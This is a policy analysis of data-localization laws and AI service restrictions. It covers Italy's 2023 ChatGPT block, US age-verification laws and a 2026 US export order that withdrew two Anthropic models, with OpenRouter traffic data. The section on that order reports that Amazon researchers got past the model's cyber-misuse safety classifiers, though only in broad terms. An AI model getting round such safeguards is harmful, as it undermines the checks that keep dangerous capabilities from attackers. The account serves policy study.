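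The interviewees argued that localization favours domestic payment companies, and that these are often more expensive and worse. Foreign payment companies stand to gain from that claim. Neither the questionnaire nor the interviews show how many firms built servers, hired a local company or left.

Estimates of the wider economic cost vary greatly with the type of rule. The OECD/WTO's economic model of world trade predicts that removing every existing localization rule would raise GDP by 0.18% worldwide and by more than 1% in low-income countries. If every country required local storage but allowed transfers, world GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. Adding a ban on transfers in finance, telecoms and computer services would raise the loss to 0.5%, and extending the ban to the whole economy would make the loss nearly nine times larger. The model drew partly on a business questionnaire, so its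 estimates are not independent of what firms told the OECD and WTO. It also accounts for the trust that data rules create, a benefit their critics often leave out. If governments scrapped all their rules on data flows, the model predicts that world GDP would fall by almost 1% because trust would decline.

### Does localization make data safer?

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, have made the most systematic case that localization weakens security. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (2025), they examine "hard" localization, which forbids sending the covered data to other countries, using ISO 27002, an international standard that sets out measures, or controls, for protecting an organisation's information. A companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo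 and colleagues, 2024), reports that localizing personal data would harm 13 of the standard's 14 groups of controls.

Data localization laws cause part of their damage by preventing any one security team from seeing all of a company's records. Suppose a thief tries stolen passwords at a bank with customers in ten countries, making two attempts in each from the same internet address. A team that can see every login record finds 20 failed attempts from that address. If each country forbids the export of its records, ten teams each see two failures, which look like typing errors.

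Localization also cuts organisations off from outside specialists. Companies worldwide spend roughly $300 billion a year on third-party security services, and many of those specialists work across borders. A country with a hard rule limits its own organisations to suppliers that can do the work locally, which may not be the best. Such rules also make it harder for organisations to warn one another of attacks, because the warnings can contain personal data. Columbia SIPA (2023), a student study of rules in 12 countries and the EU, raised the same concern after interviews. The students did the study for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security services internationally.

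This argument convincingly shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect on 13 of the 14 groups could be a serious weakening or a set of small nuisances, and the number of groups affected does not show how many more break-ins would follow. The argument also applies mainly to rules that ban transfers. Under Russia's 2014 law, for example, a company could still send its records to a security team abroad once it had entered them in Russia.

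Localization laws can also put data in physical danger. In early 2022 Ukraine adopted a law that barred government bodies from keeping official data in foreign data centres. Russia then invaded, and the law kept Ukraine's public registers on servers inside a war zone. On 12 March the cabinet allowed copies abroad, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped move the data or keep services running. Few countries face an invasion, but an earthquake or a flood can also destroy data that a law confines to one region.

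*Data Nationalism* (2015), by Chander and Lê, criticized localization more broadly ten years before Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's paper. It argued that governments were breaking up the web "without enhancing either privacy or security". Chander and Lê's main fear was political, which they summarized as "censorship + data localization = total control." Censorship determines what information citizens can receive, and localization keeps information about them where the state can reach it. They therefore feared that localization would give one government too much control, whereas critics of AI restrictions fear that control will be lost.

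Governments that adopt these laws can reasonably answer that they are worried about a different threat. A bank supervisor who needs records from a foreign company may have to ask another government for help and wait, whereas records held at home come under a local warrant. Governments also distrust foreign states. In 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies collected data, and *The Growth of Data Localization Post Snowden* describes the proposals that followed in Brazil and India. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, regards localization laws as ineffective and economically harmful, but acknowledges that American dominance in cloud computing and AI makes this fear stronger.

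Storing data locally does not protect it from US orders if an American company runs the server. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In Chander's "data localization squared", a government first asks for local servers, finds that they do not block foreign orders, and then asks for a local company as well. Hospital records held by that company would be safer from an American court but might be easier for a criminal to steal.

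### When users leave for foreign services

Data localization laws seldom push people to services that no one supervises. Companies that comply come further under the local state's control. Where some companies leave, the remaining providers are easier to supervise, but customers have less choice. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the surveys cover companies, and hardly anyone has tracked their users. The closest tests are cases in which a government pushed people off a service and they chose another.

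Russia offers a partial counterexample. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, it blocked Facebook and Instagram, along with Twitter, which it had already been slowing down. Russian companies launched replacements, but Davydov found that these had not caught on by September 2024. The only big winner was Telegram, a messaging service based in the United Arab Emirates, which rose from sixth to third place among the 20 networks within months. Its average daily reach grew from 20% of the audience in January 2022 to 42% in April 2023. Many people had therefore moved from American companies to another foreign company instead of coming under Russian control. RuTube, a Russian video site, also grew, especially when the authorities slowed down YouTube in summer 2024.

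When Ukraine's government blocked a group of Russian services in May 2017, users moved in the direction it wanted. The blocked services included VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, which ranked third and sixth among all websites by audience that April. Three years later, both had dropped out of the top group and products from Meta and Google had taken their place, which shifted power over Ukrainians' messages from Russian companies to American ones. People could still reach the Russian networks through VPNs, but few did.

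Neither case began with a localization law, and the war changed much in Russia besides access to social networks. Still, both cases show that a local state cannot count on gaining the users that a foreign company loses. Even so, every large destination was a service that a company ran and could monitor, as Binance was for India's traders. This is partly because a social network is of little use unless other people are on it, so it needs a host. A person can use a downloaded AI model alone, so AI is the case where users are most likely to move to something no company runs or can monitor.

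### What happens when AI must run at home

Several countries' cloud computing rules already restrict where AI can run. Saudi Arabia's central bank requires financial institutions to use only cloud services located in the country, which would include hosted AI models. The US Defense Department has required cloud companies to keep its data in the United States since 2015. The effect on control depends on which kind of localization a government applies to AI.

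If a law required companies only to keep a copy of their data in the country, an AI company would store records of users' requests there but could still run the model elsewhere, refuse requests and close accounts. The local regulator would gain a record of what people ask. Such a law displaces few users unless the company objects to sharing that record.

If the law requires local processing, the developer has to run its hosted model on machines in the country. It can still monitor and withdraw the model there, but the valuable weights, which it normally guards closely, are then in a building that the local police can enter. Some developers will refuse to take that risk in some countries. Others will find the market too small to justify the cost of the computers, as with the $80 million threshold above. Users who lose a hosted model can choose a provider with a local data centre or run an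 open-weight model themselves.

A rule that also requires a local operator would increase the use of open-weight models the most. The developer of a closed model would have to give its weights to another company, whereas a local company can download an open-weight model without permission. Most users would then use a model hosted by a company that answers to the local state. Dangerous use could go unnoticed if only the developer has the expertise to recognise it.

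Bans on moving records abroad would also make it harder for the developer to monitor its remaining customers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can divide the work among accounts in several countries so that no single account looks suspicious. To detect this, the developer has to compare records from all those countries, just as the bank's security team had to compare failed logins.

Data localization laws mainly reach organisations that regulators already know and can still inspect after a switch to an open-weight model. They give an anonymous person no new reason to download one. A country that pays for local open-weight hosting could still encourage their use indirectly, because it makes such models cheaper and more familiar for everyone. The OECD surveys predate most business use of these models, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

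Local servers would not protect a country from another government's decision to cut it off. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, a European data centre could not have kept them running for European customers, because the American order still bound the company. Only a copy under local control would have kept them running. A government that wants protection from such an order therefore has reason to choose the strictest form of localization, which is also the most likely to shut out closed models.

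## Studies of users whose own government blocked an online service

The OECD surveys recorded how companies expected to respond to a localization law, but the claim about AI is mostly about how users respond when a service disappears. Sudden blocks are a good way to study this because users have no time to prepare and can be compared with people elsewhere who keep their access.

### How a comparison group isolates the effect of a ban

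Suppose the share of Italian programmers who publish code on an average day falls from 20% to 18% after a ban. A holiday or a slow week could also cause that drop, so researchers compare it with the change over the same days among people outside the ban. If the French share rose from 20% to 21%, the estimated effect of the ban is the Italian change minus the French change, or −2 − 1 = −3 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

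The method assumes that, without the ban, Italian output would have changed as French output did. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before the ban. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a week with no ban and should give a result near zero. The method also assumes that the ban did not affect the comparison group. Gautam's study of India's tax violated this assumption, because displaced traders moved to the foreign exchanges he used for comparison. When no single place is a good match, researchers can build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of places that closely tracked the affected one before the rule.

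A good comparison shows how the ban affected the outcomes the researchers measured, over the days they measured them. It shows where users went only if the data cover the alternatives they turned to.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The order, made under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, temporarily limited OpenAI's handling of personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The order bound the company, not its users. According to IRIS Legal Observations, a European bulletin on media law, OpenAI itself responded by blocking access from Italy.

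OpenAI and the Garante began talking within a week. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for suspending the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, let people in Italy object to that use, and ask Italian users their age. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

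Italians therefore got back the same hosted service with more safeguards, so the block increased the regulator's control over it. The legal basis for that control later proved weak. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI after a longer investigation. The trade site PPC Land reported that the court had found Italy had no right to judge the company.

### The 50% figure and its revision

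In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers. They used time-stamped public activity on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a "release", a finished version of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days after the block, which they reported as a fall of about 50% from the average of 2.4%. They found no significant effect over the next three working days.

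This result was fragile from the start. Three broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change, nor did any of the four measures for users who listed no organisation. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95⁸). The number of events was also small. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to about 23 fewer days on which one of them published a release, out of about 46 expected.

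Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They expanded the sample to 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They also changed the main measure to whether a user produced any output on a given day, such as adding code or closing an "issue" (a logged bug or task). They classed users as less experienced if their accounts dated from 2017 or later.

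| Users | Measure | Average | Change after the block | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any output that day | 23.1% | +0.6 points | No |
| Less experienced | Any output that day | 23.4% | +1.9 points | No |
| Less experienced | Proposed code changes that project owners accepted | 2.6% | +1.2 points | Yes |
| Experienced | Closed an issue that day | 2.0% | −0.8 points | No |

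The last column corrects for the number of tests, since some will look significant by chance when researchers run many. Less experienced users seemed to produce more, and experienced users seemed to close fewer issues, a fairly routine task, but both findings are only suggestive after the correction. The improvement in less experienced users' accepted changes still holds. However, in a placebo test on the week before the block, the same measure fell by 0.6 points for the same group, so part of the later rise may be a recovery from a poor week.

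Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code that they could not check. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted beginners. The gain peaked two days after the block and then shrank. ChatGPT has improved so much since 2023 that a similar block today would probably not help beginners in this way.

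The 50% figure should no longer be cited as the ban's effect on Italian programmers. With its margin of error, the revision's overall estimate ranges from a fall of about 0.9 percentage points to a rise of about 2.1 in the share of programmers working on a given day, on a base of 23%. This rules out a large fall, but it does not show that programmers could do without AI, because GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that GitHub built with OpenAI, remained available throughout.

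### How Italians got around the block

Both papers looked for signs of evasion by comparing Italy with a synthetic control made from other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day after the block and by an average of 21 points over the week, on a scale where 100 is the peak for the period. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of other computers. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

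This evidence suggests that many Italians tried to get around the block, but it doesn't show how many succeeded. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. Neither paper measured moves to other AI tools, so it remains unknown what share of users evaded the block, switched to another tool or stopped.

People who evaded the block kept using OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could still supervise them. The Italian regulator lost more control than OpenAI did. The new privacy notice and age check were required for people connecting from Italy, so someone who left a VPN on after 28 April could have missed both.

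### Age checks on adult websites

A better-measured case of substitution comes from American laws on pornography. In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of adult content to check that visitors were adults, and two dozen other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked access from nearly all of those other states. XVideos, a large rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. Users in the blocked states could visit XVideos as before or use a VPN to reach Pornhub.

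Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to measure both responses. They preregistered the study, which means that they published their hypotheses and method before running the main analysis. This makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards, although they had already examined Louisiana. They compared each state that adopted a law with an estimate, built from states without one, of how its searches would otherwise have moved. After three months the differences were:

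| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

The direction of these changes is well established. The pattern held when Lang and colleagues reran the analysis with other dates, comparison groups and methods, producing 3,200 estimates. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same figures for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs. *Generalized synthetic control*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package mlsynth, closely reproduces three of the four estimates and comes within 0.7 points of the Pornhub estimate on Google's 100-point scale.

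The percentages in the first two rows have different bases, so they don't establish that XVideos gained nearly everything Pornhub lost. If people in a state made 200,000 searches a week for Pornhub and 100,000 for XVideos, Pornhub would lose 102,000 searches and XVideos would gain about 48,000, less than half as many. If both had started at 200,000, XVideos's gain would have equaled 94% of Pornhub's loss.

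Google also locates searchers by their IP address, so a Texan whose VPN connects through California counts as a Californian. This exaggerates the fall in Texas. VPN searches are also a poor guide to continuing use. More than half of the extra VPN searches over three months came in the first month, compared with 38% of the extra XVideos searches, probably because people need to find a VPN only once. The quick drop in Italian VPN searches in April 2023 therefore does not show that evasion was falling.

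### Where the displaced time went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to let the measurement company Comscore track their devices. Comscore knows which area each device belongs to, so a visit made through a VPN still counts in the right state. For each state where Pornhub closed, the researchers compared devices there with devices in states where it remained open, from 16 weeks before the closure to eight weeks after.

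Before the closures, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. Sites that ignored the laws accounted for 2.29 of those minutes, so nearly half of use was never displaced. The other 2.39 minutes were on sites that complied. In the second month after the closure, that time divided as follows:

- 1.41 minutes (59%) continued on the same sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs.
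- 0.49 minutes (21%) moved to sites that ignored the laws.
- 0.49 minutes (21%) stopped.

The leakage rate was therefore about 80%. Almost all the substitution went to XVideos and a similar site, XNXX, even though Comscore tracked more than 200,000 others. People moved to the best-known alternatives, which is evidence against the idea that a ban scatters users across obscure sites. In this case, however, the well-known alternatives were also the ones ignoring the law.

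The 59% estimate of evasion is probably too high, because Brown and colleagues inferred it from the time that remained on complying sites rather than observing VPN use directly. Pornhub kept 46% of its time after closing. By subtraction, the other complying sites together kept about 78%. Some of those sites let visitors prove their age, and Brown and colleagues counted that lawful use as circumvention. They also classified sites partly by checking access in May 2026, but their browsing data end in December 2024, so some sites may not have complied until after then. The Pornhub figure is the better guide to evasion of a complete block.

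If an AI ban produced the 59/21/21 split, the formula from the economic theory implies that the ban would reduce harm only if

0.59·r_e + 0.21·r_s < r_c

If evasion were no more harmful than ordinary use, the ban would reduce harm as long as the substitutes were less than about twice as harmful as the original. With the hypothetical harm values used earlier, 1.2 for evasion and 3 for substitutes, total harm would rise by about a third. When the evasion rate is high, so little use stops that even a modest shift to dangerous substitutes can outweigh the benefit.

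The sample included only adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers, whereas most people watch pornography on phones. Comscore also can't see private browsing. The evidence about minors is indirect and conflicting, so it is unclear whether the laws worked better or worse on them than on adults. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, mainly because they evaded the laws more, but households with children cut back more than households without them.

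Adult websites are also closer substitutes for one another than AI models are. They are free and show similar material, and users can change sites without rewriting software. The 21% that moved could be an upper limit on the share of firms that would switch after building their products around one AI model, at least in the first weeks. The figure could be too low for students who want help with an essay, because evading a block takes some effort and another chatbot is as easy to open as the blocked one.

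### From a short block to a lasting one

Italy's block lasted four weeks, but the revised study covers only its first four working days. OpenAI was negotiating publicly by then, so users could expect the service to return. Few would have rewritten software or bought new equipment in four days. The data can't show what they would have done after six months without it.

Substitutes were also scarcer in April 2023. No open-weight model came close to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so Italians who wanted similar quality had a strong reason to evade the block. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones, so a block today would probably cause more substitution than Italy's did, and a larger share of it could go to models that no provider supervises.

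Evasion might fall under a lasting rule. Pornhub and OpenAI could identify blocked users by their internet address, which a VPN hides, but a company facing a permanent order with heavy penalties could also check payment cards, phone numbers or identity documents. People may also lose interest in what they cannot easily reach. Kreitmeir and Raschky recount that when the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Chinese internet users free tools for getting around long-established censorship, access alone did not increase demand for uncensored information. Demand rose only when the researchers also encouraged people to use it. However, use of such tools increased when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, so people may work harder to keep a service they already use than to gain one they have never had.

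Measuring only users' first reaction can also overstate lasting substitution. When the United States moved to force the sale of TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, more than 3 million users switched to alternatives such as the Chinese app Xiaohongshu within two days, according to a count that Lang and colleagues cite. A study that ended that week would have found that a law meant to reduce Chinese control had seriously backfired by sending people to another Chinese service, but the shift was brief.

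The adult-website results were stable over the eight weeks that Brown and colleagues followed, which is some evidence that individual users settle into a new pattern quickly. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or software firms, whose contracts take longer to change. A short block is therefore a reasonable guide to how individuals evade a rule, but it probably understates how far organisations will eventually switch to alternatives.

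Later blocks of AI services differ in how much control is lost when users evade them. Italy's regulator acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app the following month. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a blocked user can reach the same model through another host or run a private copy that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026. Users who reached Grok through a VPN were still on xAI's servers, just as Italians who evaded the ChatGPT block were still on OpenAI's. A fall in use of DeepSeek's app after a block would be hard to interpret without a comparison country, because the app had become popular only weeks earlier and DeepSeek's share of AI use varies widely between countries. Even a well-measured fall would not show how many people had moved to a copy of the model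 outside the app.

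## The American order that withdrew two AI models in June 2026

Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia each cut their own residents off from a foreign AI service. In June 2026 the United States instead ordered an American developer, Anthropic, to keep two of its models from foreigners, and the company withdrew them from everyone for 18 days. Few cases test more directly whether AI restrictions push users toward less controllable alternatives, because strong open-weight models were available at the time and developers' use of rival models was recorded daily.

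### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use it to find security flaws in software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

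Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

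The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company denied any refusal.

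At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence before any export or transfer of either model to a foreigner, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

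### An untested legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds he gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that worry to have some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner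 in the world.

The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, which adds to the doubt about whether access to a hosted model is one. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

The government's best reply may be that access to a model gives away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's essay on the order found this argument unconvincing, because the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

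On 18 June, four House members from both parties questioned the order's legal basis in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July, the department's Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global.

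The form of the order affects both its legality and whether users move to other models. A private letter with no published criteria and no end date gives customers little basis for deciding whether to wait or to rewrite their software for another model.

### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On the day of the order, an official gave a more practical reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. This applies the head-start argument from Commey's model to the government's own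 networks.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of access. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive Mythos. The government approved the list, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some reporting suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos and could distil it, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this came from a single source.

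Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. As the company understood it, a user asked Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code that Amazon's researchers had obtained. The company argued that withdrawing a model over a bypass this narrow would, if applied to everyone, halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set by law.

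Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending a system. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

The comparison with weaker models answers only part of the government's case. It shows that other systems could produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but not what a more determined user could have got out of Fable 5 by the same route. Administration officials told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the bypass had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic was also testing its own product. However, Kessler said the government assesses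 such risks at the department's AI testing centre, and Anthropic says that researchers there examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the order did little for security, because hackers could already get the same help from Kimi K2.7. Even a small shift to uncontrolled models would have made it harmful on balance. If the government was right, a few weeks' delay could have been worthwhile even if much use shifted to those models.

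### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

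As part of the models' return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models so they could test them before release.

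Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. As in Italy, the government ended up with more influence over a hosted model than it had before the restriction.

Foreign defenders waited longest to regain access. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still negotiating access for its international partners. The order therefore fell hardest on some of the users whose work reduces harm. These would include hospitals and banks abroad that might have used the model to repair their systems, if they were among those partners.

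### What happened on OpenRouter

Because Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, nobody could reach them with a VPN or a borrowed account, so the evasion part of the backfire condition was close to zero. Displaced use either stopped or moved to another model. Switching to an older Claude model was easiest because it needed little new software, and it left Anthropic in control.

*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, a commentary that uses data from the OpenRouter marketplace, is the best-known evidence that users went elsewhere. It reports that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, "ate" the market share that Anthropic lost. The table converts the commentary's weekly shares into trillions of prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model. The last column adds up the commentary's daily figures, with an estimate for one missing day.

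| Week in June | All models | Anthropic | GLM, from weekly shares | GLM, from daily figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the launch | 24 | 4.6 (19.1%) | 0 (0%) | 0.4 |
| 9–15, launch and withdrawal | 29 | 5.95 (20.7%) | 0 (0%) | 0.4 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 5.7 (17.7%) | 1.5 (4.7%) | about 2.5 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 5.6 (17.6%) | 2.1 (6.7%) | about 2.3 |

Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens from its peak week to the last week of June, while GLM's reached about 2.1 trillion. Even if all the tokens Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, they would account for only about 15% of GLM's traffic (0.32 ÷ 2.14). Anthropic still handled about 23% more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before the launch. It kept roughly three-quarters of the traffic it had gained in launch week, even though Fable 5 was no longer available.

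The loss looks larger if we assume that Anthropic would have held its peak share of 20.7% as the market grew. It would then have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week, a trillion more than it did, and that difference is about half of GLM's rise. But 20.7% is a generous baseline because it comes from the week Anthropic launched its best model. With the previous week's share, the shortfall is about half a trillion tokens, or a quarter of GLM's rise. Neither calculation shows that the missing tokens went to GLM.

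GLM's new traffic more likely came from other Chinese developers. By the same calculation, traffic between the launch week and the last week of June fell by about 0.9 trillion tokens at MiniMax and 0.4 trillion at Tencent, a combined loss four times Anthropic's. Many of GLM's new users may have switched from one cheap Chinese model to another, although net totals can't show where any individual user went.

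### Why GLM rose when it did

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a much better model than its predecessor, in the same days as the order. It became available to Z.ai's subscribers on 13 June and to everyone else on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Most of the companies that offered it through OpenRouter charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus. A model that was 72–82% cheaper and near the top of several coding tests would have attracted users even without the order.

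Daily traffic figures help separate the effect of the order from that of GLM-5.2's release. Fable 5 went offline on the night of 12 June. Over the next three days, GLM's traffic on OpenRouter ran at 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, below its earlier average of 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday was below average too. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 became widely available, and reached 600 billion the next day before settling at around 330 billion. So losing Fable 5 did not by itself send people to the GLM model already on offer, but these data can't rule out that it made them more willing to try the new one four days later.

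The software company Vercel runs another service that routes requests to many models. DeepSeek's share of tokens there rose from under 1% to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). No order had withdrawn an American model that month, so a cheap Chinese model could evidently gain share faster than GLM did in June without such an order.

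Graylin and Rosenwasser nevertheless called GLM-5.2's release "the market's reply" to the order. Z.ai must have trained a model of that size well before 12 June, so the order can't have led Z.ai to build it. Z.ai may have chosen the release date or the sales pitch with the order in mind. It did advertise GLM-5.2 as a model that customers could run anywhere.

### Flaws in the OpenRouter figures

The commentary lists GLM at 0% for the first two weeks of June, but its own daily figures show GLM-5.1, the older model, at about 63 billion tokens a day, or about 1.8% of the market in the first week. The later weekly shares of 4.7% and 6.7% match GLM-5.2's traffic alone, so the weekly row seems to leave out the older model. With both models included, GLM's traffic rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens rather than 2.1 trillion, and Anthropic's fall could explain 17% of the rise instead of 15%. The combined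 traffic was also slightly lower in the fourth week of June than in the third, although the weekly shares suggest that GLM was still growing.

In each of the first two weeks, the weekly shares of eight developers add up to almost exactly 100%. That leaves no share for GLM-5.1 or other developers' models on a marketplace with 446 models, so the commentary probably left out smaller models. The commentary also dates the return of Fable 5 to 3 July, two days after Anthropic says it restored access, and places GLM-5.2's release one day after the withdrawal, when the gap was four days.

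Prompt tokens are also an imperfect measure of use. They leave out the text that models write, and they rise when software sends a model long documents, even if no more people are using the model. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models quickly, so if even they moved only modestly, most firms probably moved less over 18 days.

The most serious gap is that a marketplace can't observe anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, the group the claim is about. The GLM users in these data still used a hosting company, and Willison counted nine that offered GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter. The model was about 1.5 terabytes, which was too large for most individuals to run privately, but not for a hostile state or a well-funded company.

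### Spending held up better than volume

Anthropic lost little ground in spending. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service was 61% in April, 65% in May and 61% in June. Total spending grew 27% in June, so spending on Anthropic's models rose about 19% despite the order (1.27 × 0.61 ÷ 0.65). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share returned to 65% in July.

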